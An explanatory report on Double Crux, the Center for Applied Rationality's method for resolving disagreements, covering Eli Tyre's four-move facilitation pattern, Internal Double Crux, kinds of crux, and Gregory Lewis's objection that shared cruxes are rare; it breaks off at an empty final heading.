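# Eli Tyre on Double Crux: the method, how Tyre taught it, and its critics

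## What Double Crux is and what Tyre contributed

Double Crux is a conversational method for two people who disagree. They look for a second claim on which both their views depend, and examine that instead of arguing about the claim that divides them. The method comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. In 2016, CFAR published the first full public explanation, an essay by Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there. The copy on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, is dated 2 January 2017. Eli Tyre, who also taught for CFAR, spent several years working out how people actually find the second claim.

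A claim is a crux if changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the belief under discussion. LessWrong's *Double-Crux*, a reference entry last edited in May 2021, gives a simple example in which two people disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One thinks there are crocodiles in it and the other thinks there are none. Either would switch sides about swimming if persuaded about the crocodiles, so whether the lake has crocodiles is a double crux, meaning a crux for both of them. This report follows the capitalization in Tyre's *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, an undated post from about 2020. "Double Crux" is the method, the class or the conversation, and a "double crux" is the shared claim that the participants are looking for.

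### Arguing over conclusions

Sabien pictures a person as a black box that takes in data from the world and produces beliefs and behaviour. When two people disagree, the most tiresome response is for each to repeat their answer more loudly. A slightly more sophisticated one is to conclude that the other person must be stupid, biased or wicked. People who are tired of both often agree to disagree, which avoids further conflict but teaches them nothing.

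Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook posted on LessWrong on 24 July 2022, gives the example of two people who disagree about space exploration. Alice wants more resources for it, and Bob calls that a decadent waste. The conversation then becomes about who is for space and who is against it, and neither asks what they would need to know about the world to answer the question with any confidence.

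Giving reasons doesn't fix this alone, because people who want to win have a motive to hide which of their reasons matters. Somebody might bury the real one in a list of eleven, perhaps without meaning to, and the opponent then wastes time rebutting the irrelevant ones. Most people have also sat through a ten-minute proof of a side point that could never have changed their mind. Sabien argues that both sides misspend their effort guessing at the structure of each other's beliefs, when the other person knows that structure far better and could simply describe it.

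### The school-uniforms example

Suppose you believe A, that middle school students should wear uniforms, and your partner in the conversation believes not-A. In the CFAR essay Sabien asks the two of you to look for a statement B that meets three conditions:

- You disagree about B too. You think it is true and your partner thinks it is false.
- B is crucial to your belief in A. If B turned out to be false, that would be enough to make you think A was false.
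- Not-B is crucial to your partner's belief in not-A. If B turned out to be true, your partner would come round to A.

Sabien's candidate for B is that uniforms smooth out class distinctions, since rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. Your partner thinks this is wildly optimistic. Even so, the two of you may agree that the case for uniforms stands or falls with it, and the conditions above guarantee that you do:

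| | If uniforms do smooth out class distinctions (B) | If they do not (not-B) |
|---|---|---|
| You | For uniforms, as you are now | Against uniforms, having changed your mind |
| Your partner | For uniforms, having changed their mind | Against uniforms, as they are now |

The two people agree in each column. Both think that A is true if B is true, and false if B is false. They disagree about uniforms only because they disagree about B.

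Sabien counts this as progress even before anybody has settled B, and the handbook chapter goes further by defining the method's victory condition as agreement on the same if-then statements. There is a good case for this, because the pair began with opposite conclusions and no shared idea of what would decide between them. Now they have a test they both accept, they know what evidence to look for, and they can stop arguing about the price of blazers.

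The three conditions are too easy to meet, though, because A itself meets them. You and your partner disagree about A, and each of you would change your mind about A if you changed your mind about A. A rewording of A would meet them too, but finding one isn't progress. Sabien states the useful requirement only as an ideal, which is that B should be closer to reality than A, meaning more concrete, better defined and easier to check. The claim about class distinctions perhaps partly meets this requirement. In such a case, Sabien advises starting again from B and looking for a C on which B depends, then a D, until the pair reach something they can research or test by experiment.

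The if-then statements also describe two particular people, who may be mistaken about themselves. Sabien grants this in the handbook chapter, using an example similar to the uniforms case. Someone supports dress codes because they think dress codes reduce distraction and weaken class divisions among students. If shown clear evidence that dress codes do neither, this person may stop supporting them, or may find that they had other, unstated reasons. Sabien's 2022 definition is accordingly looser. B now needs only the potential to influence either person's view of A, whereas in 2016 the falsity of B had to be enough to change it. The looser definition is much easier to satisfy, which matters when critics doubt that double cruxes are common.

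### What the method presupposes

The method depends on people being willing to say what would change their minds. Sabien lists four attitudes in the CFAR essay. The first is epistemic humility, or accepting that you might be the one who is wrong. The second is good faith, the assumption that other people's beliefs have causes that you would also have responded to. The third is confidence that almost any well-defined question has a true answer, even a question nobody could answer in practice, such as how many grasshoppers are alive right now. The fourth is curiosity, and an interest in the other person's thinking is enough if you lack a pure love of truth. CFAR lectured on the first two and expected people to absorb the others during a workshop.

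Good faith is the hardest of these to defend, since some people do argue dishonestly. Sabien defends it with an analogy to drawing marbles from a bag that is 70% black and 30% white. Asked to predict the next ten draws, many people include a few whites because the result looks more realistic, but black is the best guess for every draw. Someone who always guesses black will be right 70% of the time in the long run, while someone who guesses white at random for three draws in ten will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Sabien argues that, in the same way, we will misjudge people least often if we assume good faith of everyone unless we have clear and specific evidence against a particular person.

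The arithmetic is right, but the analogy also assumes that most people argue in good faith, which Sabien asserts, and that trusting a dishonest person does about as much harm as suspecting an honest one. The second assumption is plausible between colleagues but much less so in a negotiation with a stranger.

Sabien also separates a strong version of the method, in which both people know it and have agreed to use it, from a weak version, in which only one of them does. The weak version is delicate because a proposal to talk about underlying reasons sounds like a trap to someone who is already angry. Sabien advises asking what the other person sees that you don't, and opening your own beliefs to challenge as an example for them to follow. Tyre takes a more relaxed view in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, writing that good faith and an interest in the truth make the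 method much easier but are not strictly required, and that with some extra skills it is possible to have a productive conversation even with someone who is defensive or upset.

### The five steps of 2016

Sabien ended the CFAR essay with the procedure that then stood in CFAR's handbook:

1. **Find a disagreement.** The two people may hold opposite beliefs, or they may only have different credences, meaning that one takes a claim to be 60% likely and the other 90%.
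2. **Operationalise it.** They define their terms and restate the disagreement as a specific case or action. Whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning is easier to discuss than whether you should be more outgoing.
3. **Seek double cruxes.** Each person looks for their own cruxes and the two compare results, or they search together, making claims and saying what it would take to make them give those claims up.
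4. **Resonate.** Each spends some time imagining the world from both sides of the proposed double crux, and checks for unspoken hesitation about the if-then statement.
5. **Repeat.**

Some disagreements end at the second step because they were about words. Sabien counts that as a success. The handbook chapter includes a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. His analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but Kent then found that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

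The fourth step is meant to catch false cruxes. Sabien imagines someone saying that uniforms would halve bullying, then pausing, realizing they don't believe it, and falling back on a vaguer thought about overt bullying. Without the pause, the pair might have researched a figure that mattered to neither of them.

The third step, finding cruxes, is the hard part of the method. Sabien said it was the weakest part of CFAR's versions of the class and involved "some form of magic" that the instructors had not pinned down. Some people can name their cruxes at once, while others soon feel that their position is fundamental and can't be broken down. Sabien suggested that people who get nowhere by asking "why?" describe the better world they expect to follow and look for the assumptions they are making. He also suggested paying attention to the small tastes and judgements that people normally suppress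 out of politeness, and looking for your own cruxes before hearing your partner's, so that theirs don't anchor your thinking. These are sensible ways to help each person list their own cruxes, but they offer much less help in getting from two private lists to one shared claim.

### Tyre's work, and why they set the steps aside

Tyre worked on this problem. In 2016 Sabien had named six people who were experimenting with the method: Tyre, Julia Galef, Kenzi Amodei, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Sabien. By October 2017 Tyre was a contractor for CFAR. Tyre taught the Double Crux class at workshops and ran half-day and full-day weekend sessions to develop and test new material. Tyre was also the main developer of "Finding Cruxes", a class taken before Double Crux that trained people to examine the structure of their own beliefs. Sabien credits Tyre with it in the handbook chapter and adds that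 no written version existed in 2022.

Tyre published their approach in a group of LessWrong posts. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* appeared on 27 May 2020, and *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, which reduces the search to four moves, followed on 22 July 2020. In the second post, Tyre also writes that nobody else connected with CFAR has taught the method as often or worked on it as much. This is Tyre's own assessment, but Sabien's credit for "Finding Cruxes" at least confirms that Tyre had a central part in the teaching.

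Tyre states their differences with the published method most directly in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*. They do not endorse the five steps, in that order, as the best way to steer a conversation. They regard the list as an early attempt to set down some helpful moves. They write that finding double cruxes is much more complicated in practice and depends on many rules of thumb and trigger-action plans (TAPs), CFAR's term for trained habits of the form "when X happens, do Y". They do not object to the second step, since they attribute about 60% of the method's power to being specific.

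Their main complaint concerns the third. Tyre grants that writing out your own cruxes is useful, but in their experience double cruxes usually emerge when one person makes a point and the other checks whether it is a crux for them too, rather than when two people write out their cruxes separately.

Tyre reports this as an observation and doesn't say how many cases it rests on. The uniforms example suggests why it might be true. Comparing lists works only if one person's list includes a claim and the other's includes its negation. You might write that uniforms smooth out class distinctions. Your partner, who thinks the idea absurd, is unlikely to list "uniforms do not smooth out class distinctions" as a reason for opposing them. They will write about cost or freedom of expression. The lists don't overlap, so you may both conclude that you have no double crux. But if you ask your partner whether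 they would accept uniforms if the effect were real, they may immediately say yes. It is easier to recognise a crux in someone else's argument than to think of it yourself, particularly when you have never taken the claim seriously.

Lists are even less promising for the kind of conversation Tyre has in mind. Their ideal case is two people who must make a real decision together and both have strong gut feelings about it. Tyre describes Double Crux as nearly always a conversation between two people's "system 1's", the psychologists' label for fast, intuitive judgement. It can even start from intuitions that neither person trusts. Tyre imagines Alice and Bob, who lean opposite ways on open borders but agree that they are not economists and would have to do a lot of research before deciding anything. Someone in that position may have no list of reasons to offer.

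It would be unfair to treat this as a refutation of Sabien, whose third step already allowed for a joint search as well as a comparison of lists. Sabien also offered the procedure mainly as food for thought and warned that it had holes, since CFAR had designed it to accompany an hour-long lecture and several exercises. CFAR's instructors kept revising it, and by late 2017 they were teaching quite different steps at workshops than they had a year before. But the 2022 handbook chapter has the same five steps as the 2016 essay, so its readers learn a procedure that Tyre had stopped recommending.

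## Tyre's four moves for finding a double crux, and variants of the method

Tyre has a third person, the facilitator, ask the two people who disagree a short series of questions instead of having them compare lists. People had often told Tyre that the valuable part of Double Crux was the habits that go with it, such as curiosity and paraphrasing, and that the search for a shared crux hardly mattered. In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre agrees that the habits matter most, and they take up most of the time in Tyre's training sessions. But Tyre also thinks that double cruxes are a very efficient way through a disagreement, and the post sets out the smallest set of moves that will find one.

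### The four moves

Tyre's example is deliberately silly. Alex drinks tea all the time and thinks more people should. Barbra thinks tea is bad and nobody should drink it. The facilitator starts with Barbra:

1. Confirm the point. Barbra says that tea is bad because it causes cancer. The facilitator repeats this back and asks whether that is what she thinks. She says yes.
2. Check that the point is a crux for her. The facilitator asks whether she would be fine with people drinking tea if she found out that it didn't cause cancer. She says yes, since cancer is her main worry.
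3. Ask whether the other person believes it. The facilitator asks Alex whether tea causes cancer. Alex says no and thinks the idea is crazy.
4. Check that it is a crux for the other person too. The facilitator asks Alex to set aside how realistic the idea seems, and to say whether finding out that tea does cause cancer would change their mind. Alex, who has always been opposed to cancer, says yes.

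The answers are yes, yes, no and yes, so the claim that tea causes cancer is a double crux. Alex and Barbra high-five, write it down and start again, looking for a double crux about whether tea causes cancer.

### Inconvenient answers

Tyre warns that in a real conversation one of the answers is quite likely to come out the other way. Even if each convenient answer had an independent 80% chance, all four would come up only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Tyre says the facilitator must respond to whatever answer comes, but doesn't go through the cases. The next four paragraphs work them out from the definition of a crux and are not part of Tyre's post.

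If Barbra rejects the paraphrase, the facilitator simply tries other wordings until she accepts one. It is much worse if she accepts a bad paraphrase out of politeness, because the remaining questions will then be about a claim she doesn't hold.

Barbra might say that she would still oppose tea even if it didn't cause cancer. Then cancer is not a crux for her, and Alex can stop preparing to rebut that claim. The facilitator should ask what would still be wrong with tea and test her answer next. She may have two reasons, such as cancer and lost sleep, that are each enough on their own. She would then change her mind only if both were false, so the facilitator has to test them together.

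Suppose instead that Alex agrees that tea causes cancer. Then the pair's disagreement about tea can't come from that claim. Asking whether it would change Alex's mind is also of little use, because Alex already believes it and likes tea anyway. They must differ over how much the cancer matters, perhaps because Alex thinks the risk is tiny or that adults should be free to take it. The facilitator can go straight to that difference.

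Finally, Alex might think the cancer claim is false but say they would recommend tea even if it were true. Cancer is then a crux only for Barbra. Research could still end the disagreement, but only in Alex's favour, by convincing Barbra that tea is harmless. The facilitator could ask how large a risk would change Alex's mind and test that stronger claim with both of them, or switch roles and ask Alex what is so good about tea.

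### Distillation, order and written records

Barbra states her reason in three words, but most people talk around the point for many paragraphs. The facilitator then has to find a simple statement, or often a very short story, that the speaker enthusiastically agrees captures the point without leaving out any important detail. Tyre calls this distillation. The result may still contain several claims, but it is clear enough for the facilitator to ask whether it is a crux.

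Tyre added the passage on distillation because of a conversation in an online training session. A participant had disagreed with someone about whether advertising was bad on balance, and the double crux they found was how bad its bad parts were. The participant complained that this restated the original disagreement. Tyre wasn't sure what would have helped. The participant suggested collecting several cruxes and continuing with the most substantive one. That seems a better remedy than distillation, because a circular reason is still circular when it is summarized accurately.

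Each move can take fifteen minutes, so Tyre describes them as phases of a conversation as well as questions. A good facilitator keeps track of the current phase and reminds the participants of it when they get lost. In a two-person conversation, one participant can do this, but Tyre finds beginners struggle to guide the conversation while also examining their own beliefs. He therefore has them practise as facilitators, and recommends a facilitator for nearly all tricky conversations.

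The facilitator also has to choose whose reasons to test first. Tyre suggests starting with the person closer to making a positive claim beyond the default, though he calls this only one heuristic. Here the facilitator would start with Barbra, since most people assume that tea is harmless. The rule makes sense because someone who defends the default may have no reason beyond not having heard a good objection.

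In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre advises participants to write down the chain of double cruxes where both can see it. They need the record because they must follow the chain down and then back up. Extending Tyre's tea example, suppose Alex and Barbra agree that the cancer claim depends on a particular study, and that the study's reliability depends on whether the researchers allowed for smoking. They look it up and find that the researchers didn't. Barbra stops trusting the study, then asks herself whether she still thinks tea causes cancer, and then whether she still objects to tea.

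Tyre says that finding you have changed your mind at the top of the chain is "like magic". Going back up the chain also tests Barbra's prediction that she would be fine with harmless tea. If she still objects, she has a reason she hadn't mentioned, and the pair can look for it.

### Where Tyre thinks the method works best

Tyre doesn't explain why the ideal case is a joint decision that both people have strong gut feelings about, but the reasons seem fairly clear. With a joint decision, the pair can't agree to disagree, and they know when they can stop. Strong feelings help with the crux check, because a person can imagine that the claim is false and notice whether the feeling changes.

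Tyre credits operationalising with about 60% of the method's power. For example, someone who doubts that advertising is worthwhile on balance might ask about a specific case, such as beer commercials. Tyre estimates that about half of disagreements disappear when people do this, but adds that this happens less often than people think. Two people who agree on all the facts and every specific case, but still have different attitudes to the question, should treat that as a warning sign.

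These are personal estimates. Tyre says at the start of the post that they won't defend or substantiate most of the beliefs in it, and it's unclear what 60% of a method's power means. But if the second number is roughly right, a facilitator should ask for a specific case before looking for cruxes, because about half the time no disagreement will be left.

### Refused hypotheticals and long conversations

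The crux checks require people to reason from a claim they think is false. In a comment on Tyre's post, the LessWrong user shminux objected that almost nobody will do this with a core belief. In shminux's example, someone who trusts vaccines is asked what they would think if vaccines caused autism. They will say that researchers have debunked the idea and accuse the questioner of trolling. Someone who believes that vaccines cause autism, if asked to imagine that they don't, will say that the media have brainwashed the questioner.

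Tyre concedes much of this. Some people may be unable to separate "would this matter?" from "is this true?", and anyone finds it harder as the conversation gets heated. In public, a person who admits that a claim would change their mind can also sound to a casual listener as if they endorse it. Tyre recommends practice, sincere curiosity and offering your own cruxes first. They also suggest looking for a "bucket error", CFAR's term for treating two questions as one, so that conceding one seems to concede the other.

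Tyre gives the example of a conversation about Black Lives Matter in the summer of 2020, in which Tyre asked whether the other person would feel differently about the movement if its leaders were badly wrong about how to bring about change. After the conversation drifted from the question twice, Tyre gently pointed this out and suggested that the person might be trying to protect something. They worked out that the protests were a strategy for social change but also an expression of pain and rage, which the person thought it wrong to tell people to suppress. The leaders' mistakes would therefore not have been a crux on their own. Tyre had thought of the movement only as a strategy, and the conversation changed that view.

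The example shows that a person may refuse to answer for a good reason that they haven't yet put into words. But it doesn't do much to answer shminux. Tyre calls it "easy mode" because the other person was someone they already knew and trusted, who had practiced introspection and knew about bucket errors. The people in the vaccine example have none of these advantages.

Another commenter complained about the effort Double Crux takes. In their experience, it is easiest when the disagreement is uninteresting, while the real cruxes of important disagreements are buried under so much "human baggage" that few people will dig for them. Tyre broadly agrees, and prefers to set aside at least four hours for a real conversation. Most of that time goes to dealing with defensiveness and other emotional reactions, or to translating one person's way of thinking into the other's, and comparatively little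 to finding cruxes. Tyre says people are more willing to spend the time once they have seen the method work.

A four-hour conversation between two people and a facilitator takes twelve hours of their combined time. That might be worthwhile for two colleagues who must choose a strategy for the next year, but it is hard to justify for most other disagreements. The length also means that the four moves describe only a small part of what Tyre does in a difficult conversation.

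### Using the method alone, or with more than two people

Tyre says that you can do almost everything in a Double Crux conversation unilaterally. You can paraphrase, ask for specifics, and say which of the other person's points would change your mind. Many people enjoy being listened to sincerely even if they have little interest in the truth, and Tyre thinks that apparent indifference to truth is often a defence that curiosity and empathy can soften. The exception is the four-move pattern, which Tyre doubts you can easily apply unilaterally. It depends on both people answering the crux questions.

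Some people go further and look only for their own cruxes. One commenter on the post states a view, then says what would change it, and compares this to an athletic stance with bent knees. Another suggests training people in "single cruxing" to make clear that the aim isn't to change the other person's mind. Tyre likes the bent-knees comparison but disapproves of the idea that single cruxes are all that matters, because people who hold it overlook the power of the full method. Knowing your own crux doesn't tell you whether settling it would change anyone else's mind. Tyre admits that most people find the full method frustrating and the nearby version useful, but maintains that the original is excellent "at least in some limited circumstances".

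Tyre is much less flexible about adding people, and says "triple crux" is not feasible. If three people have a stake in the decision, two of them should Double Crux first, and then one of them should do it with the third. Tyre explains only that things get exponentially trickier as the group grows. Tyre puts the method's limit at about six people.

A likely reason is that people who share a conclusion often hold it on different grounds. Suppose a third person, Carl, also opposes tea, but because of the cost. The cancer claim is a double crux for Alex and Barbra but irrelevant to Carl. If Alex and Barbra settle it first, one of them can then look for a different crux with Carl about cost. Six people form fifteen pairs, any of which might need its own crux, which would help explain why Tyre would use other methods for larger groups.

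### Internal Double Crux

Internal Double Crux (IDC) applies the same approach to a disagreement within one person. CFAR used to call the technique "propagating urges". Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, says in *my low-quality thoughts on why CFAR didn't get farther* (2022) that she developed it partly by thinking about how mathematically minded people read textbooks. They accept that a proof is sound, notice that the theorem still isn't obvious to them, and argue with themselves until they see why it must be true. Sabien's handbook chapter, *Internal Double Crux* (2022), describes an older and simpler version that he continued to teach after Salamon's version had changed.

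Sabien argues for it by analogy with two people who have the same information but make different predictions, at least one of whom must be wrong. Similarly, if you want to get good at running but never want to leave the couch, at least one of the models behind those desires must be wrong or incomplete. A commenter pointed out that desires, unlike predictions, are often neither true nor false. That seems right, since exercise and rest can both be worth having even when there is time for only one. The argument works better for the beliefs behind the desires, such as the belief that a run will be miserable.

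The chapter's steps are as follows:

1. Find an internal disagreement. Sabien suggests looking for a "should", meaning an urge to do something other than what you are doing. In his example you are watching Netflix and feel that you should go running.
2. Draw two dots at the top of a sheet of paper and name the two sides fairly. "Laze around" won't do, because nobody who wanted to stay on the couch would choose that name.
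3. Start with whichever side feels more urgent, or flip a coin. Speak from inside that point of view, and write down one important thing that the other side doesn't understand.
4. Switch sides and acknowledge a grain of truth in what you have just written.
5. From the same side, add one point in reply. The part of you that wants to stay in might say that it has been a rough week, so it makes sense that you have skipped three runs.
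6. Keep alternating until the conflict dissolves or turns into a different one. If it turns into a different one, take a new sheet and choose new names.

You also act as the moderator, so when an outburst comes you write it down, then go back and ask for the acknowledgement that should have come first. Sabien recommends 30 to 90 minutes for each of the first few attempts, and says people can later do it in five minutes or even five seconds.

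The chapter's steps don't include a crux check, which would mean asking whether one side would give way if a particular claim were false. LessWrong's *Internal Double Crux*, a reference entry last edited in 2023, gives different steps: find an internal disagreement, operationalise it, seek double cruxes and resonate. This is nearly the published procedure for two people, while Sabien's version is closer to mediation.

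An example appears on a wiki page that is also called *Internal Double Crux*. Anna, presumably Salamon, was about to take part in a physics demonstration with a bowling ball on a pendulum. In the usual version, you release the ball from in front of your face and stand still while it swings back, since it can't rise higher than where it started. Part of her thought this was obviously safe because of the physics, while another part was afraid. When she attended to the fear, she pictured herself leaning forward after letting go, a real danger that the physics argument had left out. It was easy to fix, so she stood up straight against something solid.

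Tyre recommends IDC to anyone who wants to get better at Double Crux. They advise taking every move that works in one method and trying it in the other, even when this seems silly, and say they have learned a lot this way. Tyre doesn't list examples, but one might be asking two people to acknowledge a grain of truth in each other's last point before replying. Sabien also thinks the skills transfer and would teach IDC first, although most CFAR workshops taught Double Crux first.

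### Cautions about Internal Double Crux

Sabien says that IDC has no formal research behind it and labels the chapter "preliminary/tentative". This label is for CFAR's most hypothetical material, including untested or anecdotal conjectures (Sabien 2021, *Participant Handbook*).

Salamon's concerns are more serious. She ran many people through a 90-minute IDC exercise about whether the risk from AI was real. She meant it to improve their reasoning, but gave it a prominent place in CFAR's programmes largely because it seemed to persuade people to take the risk seriously. She now guesses that IDC often led people to overpower the less verbal parts of their minds with verbal arguments, even when the arguments were wrong. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burnout. He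 went back to work on AI safety and burnt out again about a year later. Salamon says she has several similar stories, and that people often used IDC to talk themselves into things they already had a motive to believe.

Sabien replied that nobody had reported this problem to him after about a dozen classes of 30 people. That is weak reassurance about the older version, because Bob wouldn't have reported a problem after his session either. Another commenter described people who take in all the concerns of their more verbal side and perhaps 30% of the other's, then believe they have completely resolved the conflict. Sabien accepted the point. He teaches Focusing first, a technique from the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin for putting vague bodily feelings into words, partly because it helps with this.

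A commenter who had helped develop a rival technique also objected that the two-sided format pushes a person's motives into two coalitions even when there are more than two. This is similar to the difficulty with Carl, except that here the three parties are motives within one person.

IDC may also stop working for people who were once good at it. *Internalizing Internal Double Crux*, a 2018 post by the LessWrong user TurnTrout, includes a two-minute internal dialogue about the fear of not getting a research internship. TurnTrout later added a note saying that within a year or two they could no longer resolve internal conflicts this way, and didn't know why.

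## Kinds of crux, and whether disagreements really have them

People learning Double Crux sometimes find a claim that seems to be a crux but doesn't fit the pattern they expected. Tyre wrote *A taxonomy of Cruxes* to clear up such confusion. Its distinctions help in judging the main objection to the method, which is that few serious disagreements have a crux.

### Conjunctive cruxes

Sometimes no single claim would change your mind but two together would. Tyre calls the pair a conjunctive crux. One man told Tyre he would sign up for cryonics (having his body frozen after death in the hope of later revival) if it cost about $50 a month and if he wanted to be identified with the people involved. Neither condition alone would have persuaded him.

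Tyre says that two-part cruxes are common, three-part cruxes less so, and ten-part cruxes implausible. Someone who says they would have to be wrong about ten things before changing their mind has probably missed a simpler claim behind several of them. Tyre advises stepping back and testing a very superficial summary of the position first. Tyre is also suspicious of technical papers that offer ten arguments and treat each as sufficient, because the arguments often share an assumption and would all fail if it were false.

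Tyre doubts ten-part cruxes because most people can't keep ten things in mind at once. That is a good reason to doubt a person who claims to have one. But the person's belief may still rest on ten or more things, since people often can't list everything that has influenced them.

### Causal and evidential cruxes

You find a causal crux by asking why you believe something. Someone who instinctively dislikes school uniforms might realise that they expect uniforms to squash creativity. If they would drop their opposition on learning that uniforms don't squash creativity, that expectation is a causal crux.

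You find an evidential crux by asking what you could learn that would change your mind. At one of Tyre's training sessions, two participants disagreed about whether advertising destroys value on balance. One said he would change his mind if he came to think that beer commercials didn't destroy value. He thought they were an especially strong example of the harm, so if he was wrong about them, he was probably wrong about advertising in general, even though they weren't the reason for his view.

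The example may not generalise, perhaps because beer commercials are harmless for some reason peculiar to beer. Tyre doubts that this happens much more often than people settle a causal crux and then find it was incomplete. In both cases, the remedy is to go back up the chain and add the missing condition. A commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* pointed out that finding a consequence of your belief to be false doesn't remove whatever first convinced you, so you know you have made a mistake but not where it is.

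A useful proxy also has to be easier to examine than the original question. One of Tyre's trainees complained about a crux that wasn't easier, namely how bad the bad parts of advertising are. (Tyre doesn't say in his posts whether it came from the same conversation as the beer commercials.) The net value of advertising is its benefits minus its harms, so if two people roughly agree about the benefits, asking how large the harms are amounts to asking the original question. This crux can pass all four of Tyre's checks without helping the pair make progress. With beer commercials, they could at least look at what happens to drinking when a government bans the ads.

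### Which way a crux points

Tyre calls a crux monodirectional if it settles the question in one direction only. For example, an employee might warn you that a proposed project would bankrupt your small business. If you became convinced of this, you would drop the project. But learning that the business could afford it wouldn't be enough reason to go ahead, because you would still have to ask whether the project was any good.

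A bidirectional crux settles the question whether it turns out to be true or false. Tyre's example is someone who will support whichever health care scheme produces the most quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long people live with how healthy they are. Cruxes like this are convenient, but two one-directional cruxes that point opposite ways are enough for a double crux.

One-directional cruxes also produce what Tyre calls pseudo-cruxes. One example is the claim that school uniforms eat people. Nearly everyone who supports uniforms would stop if they became convinced of it, so it is technically a crux for them. It also seems important to opponents, who would still oppose uniforms on this ground if all their other arguments failed. But nobody believes it, so it can't explain why the two sides disagree. Tyre guesses that a novice stumbles on something like this about one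 time in a hundred. The four moves prevent this by starting from a point that one person believes and then checking that the other doesn't.

### The objection that cruxes are rare

Gregory Lewis, posting on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, argued in *Contra double crux* (2017) that disagreements usually lack the cruxes the method looks for. On difficult topics, a careful person's credence tends to reflect many considerations of moderate weight. Lewis doubts that God exists, partly because of the argument that a good and all-powerful god wouldn't allow so much suffering, but would expect to stay fairly sceptical if somebody refuted it. A believer who came to accept the argument might likewise go on believing because of other evidence.

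Shared cruxes must be rarer still. Suppose one person in five has a crux on some topic. If people's chances of having one are independent, both members of a pair will have one only 4% of the time, and their cruxes may still differ. Lewis, for example, had bet money against Carl Shulman on whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but Shulman might reasonably lose and still think well of the institute on other grounds.

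One partial answer is that, as Tyre observed, people recognise cruxes in their partner's arguments more easily than they think of them alone. A commenter similarly told Lewis that everyone has an implicit crux, which is that they have already heard every very strong argument against their view. Lewis replied that this rarely helps on topics where experts disagree, because the experts on the other side have usually heard the argument already. That seems right for the existence of God, but less so for two colleagues planning next year's budget, who may well each know things the other doesn't.

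Lewis also thought that a crux could be a bad sign. If experts weigh many considerations on a controversial question, but your view depends on one claim that you could easily be talked out of, you have probably given that claim too much weight. Two people who make the same mistake may find a double crux, settle it and become more confident in a badly formed belief.

He recommended an alternative he had seen very good philosophers use. Two people notice that their credences differ widely, and each offers the considerations that most influence their own view. They rank these by how much each would change somebody's credence, taking into account how likely anyone is to change their mind about it. Then they discuss them in that order, moving on when the next one looks more productive. They don't need to find anything that would change both people's minds, and they can stop when reading a book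 would be more useful than talking.

Lewis notes that a utilitarian and a deontologist (roughly, someone who judges acts by their results and someone who judges them by duties) often know that their moral theories are a double crux for a question like euthanasia. They talk about something else because neither expects to abandon their moral theory in one conversation. So even a genuine double crux can be the wrong thing to discuss when people hold their views firmly, and Tyre's four moves don't test for this.

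### The crux rule

In the comments, Lewis proposed a way to check whether people's stated cruxes really are cruxes. Let B be the belief and C the crux. If not-C implies not-B, then B can be true only when C is also true, so B can't be more probable than C:

P(B) ≤ P(C)

Someone who is 90% sure that advertising is harmful, but only 60% sure of the claim they call their crux, has contradicted themselves. Lewis offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people who know the method would contain this contradiction.

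People might reply that they never meant anything so strict. A CFAR staff member argued in the same discussion that being a crux is a matter of degree, and perhaps losing C would only leave someone undecided about B. The following calculation, which is not Lewis's or Tyre's, shows what happens to the limit in that case. If C has a credence of 0.6, and B would fall to 0.5 without it, then even if C makes B certain:

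P(B) ≤ 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

So 90% confidence in B is still too high if C is a crux and the person is only 60% sure of it. To be consistent, they would have to remain at least 75% sure of B after giving up C, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Few people would call that changing their mind, so a facilitator could ask for both credences before spending an hour on a supposed crux.

The rule also limits how many cruxes a confident belief can have. The same staff member imagined someone who wants a higher top rate of tax and has three cruxes: that there is too much inequality, that the increase would do little economic harm, and that extra public spending is worthwhile. If all three are necessary and independent, and the person is 80% sure of each, they can be at most 51% sure that the tax should go up (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

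Lewis replied to the looser definition that we already have a term, "strong consideration", for a claim that pushes us some way towards a belief. He is right that "crux" adds little if it means only that. But asking "how far would this move you?" is useful whatever we call the answer, and Lewis ranks considerations the same way in his own procedure.

### Tyre's replies

Tyre broadly agreed with Lewis's post, granting that people often don't find a double crux and can make progress without one. But Tyre disagreed with Lewis about how rare cruxes are, particularly when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do. Lewis's examples were a different sort of disagreement, so both may be right about the cases they had in mind.

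Tyre also argued that a belief can have many supports and still have a crux. You have lots of reasons to think acceleration due to gravity is about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and experiments you did at school. If you found out you were on the moon, all of them would become irrelevant at once, though none would have been wrong. Tyre thinks many stubborn disagreements are like this. The two people accept the same evidence but disagree about which of it matters, and neither notices because each takes their background assumptions for granted.

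The example shows that such a structure is possible, but not that it is common. It satisfies the crux rule only because you are almost certain you are on Earth, and for the same reason you would rarely meet anyone who disagreed. Tyre needs cases where people actually disagree about the background.

One double crux came up in a real conversation about open borders. One person was astonished to learn that the other expected almost the same number of people to immigrate under open borders as under existing US policy. The pair resolved this with published statistics and a rough estimate. Tyre treats surprise like this as a clue to a crux. Another clue is that someone quickly concedes your best arguments without changing their view. In an example that Tyre partly fictionalised, someone accepts everything you tell them about the damage from climate change but still doesn't think cutting emissions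 is important, because they expect things to get so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) will help.

By 2020, Tyre was more confident. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, they write that double cruxes are common and that most disagreements have implicit ones, though these can be hard to identify. This claim is compatible with their earlier concession that people often fail to find one, but it is also hard to test, because a failed search might mean that there was no double crux or that nobody looked well enough.

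### Fifty considerations and a generating belief

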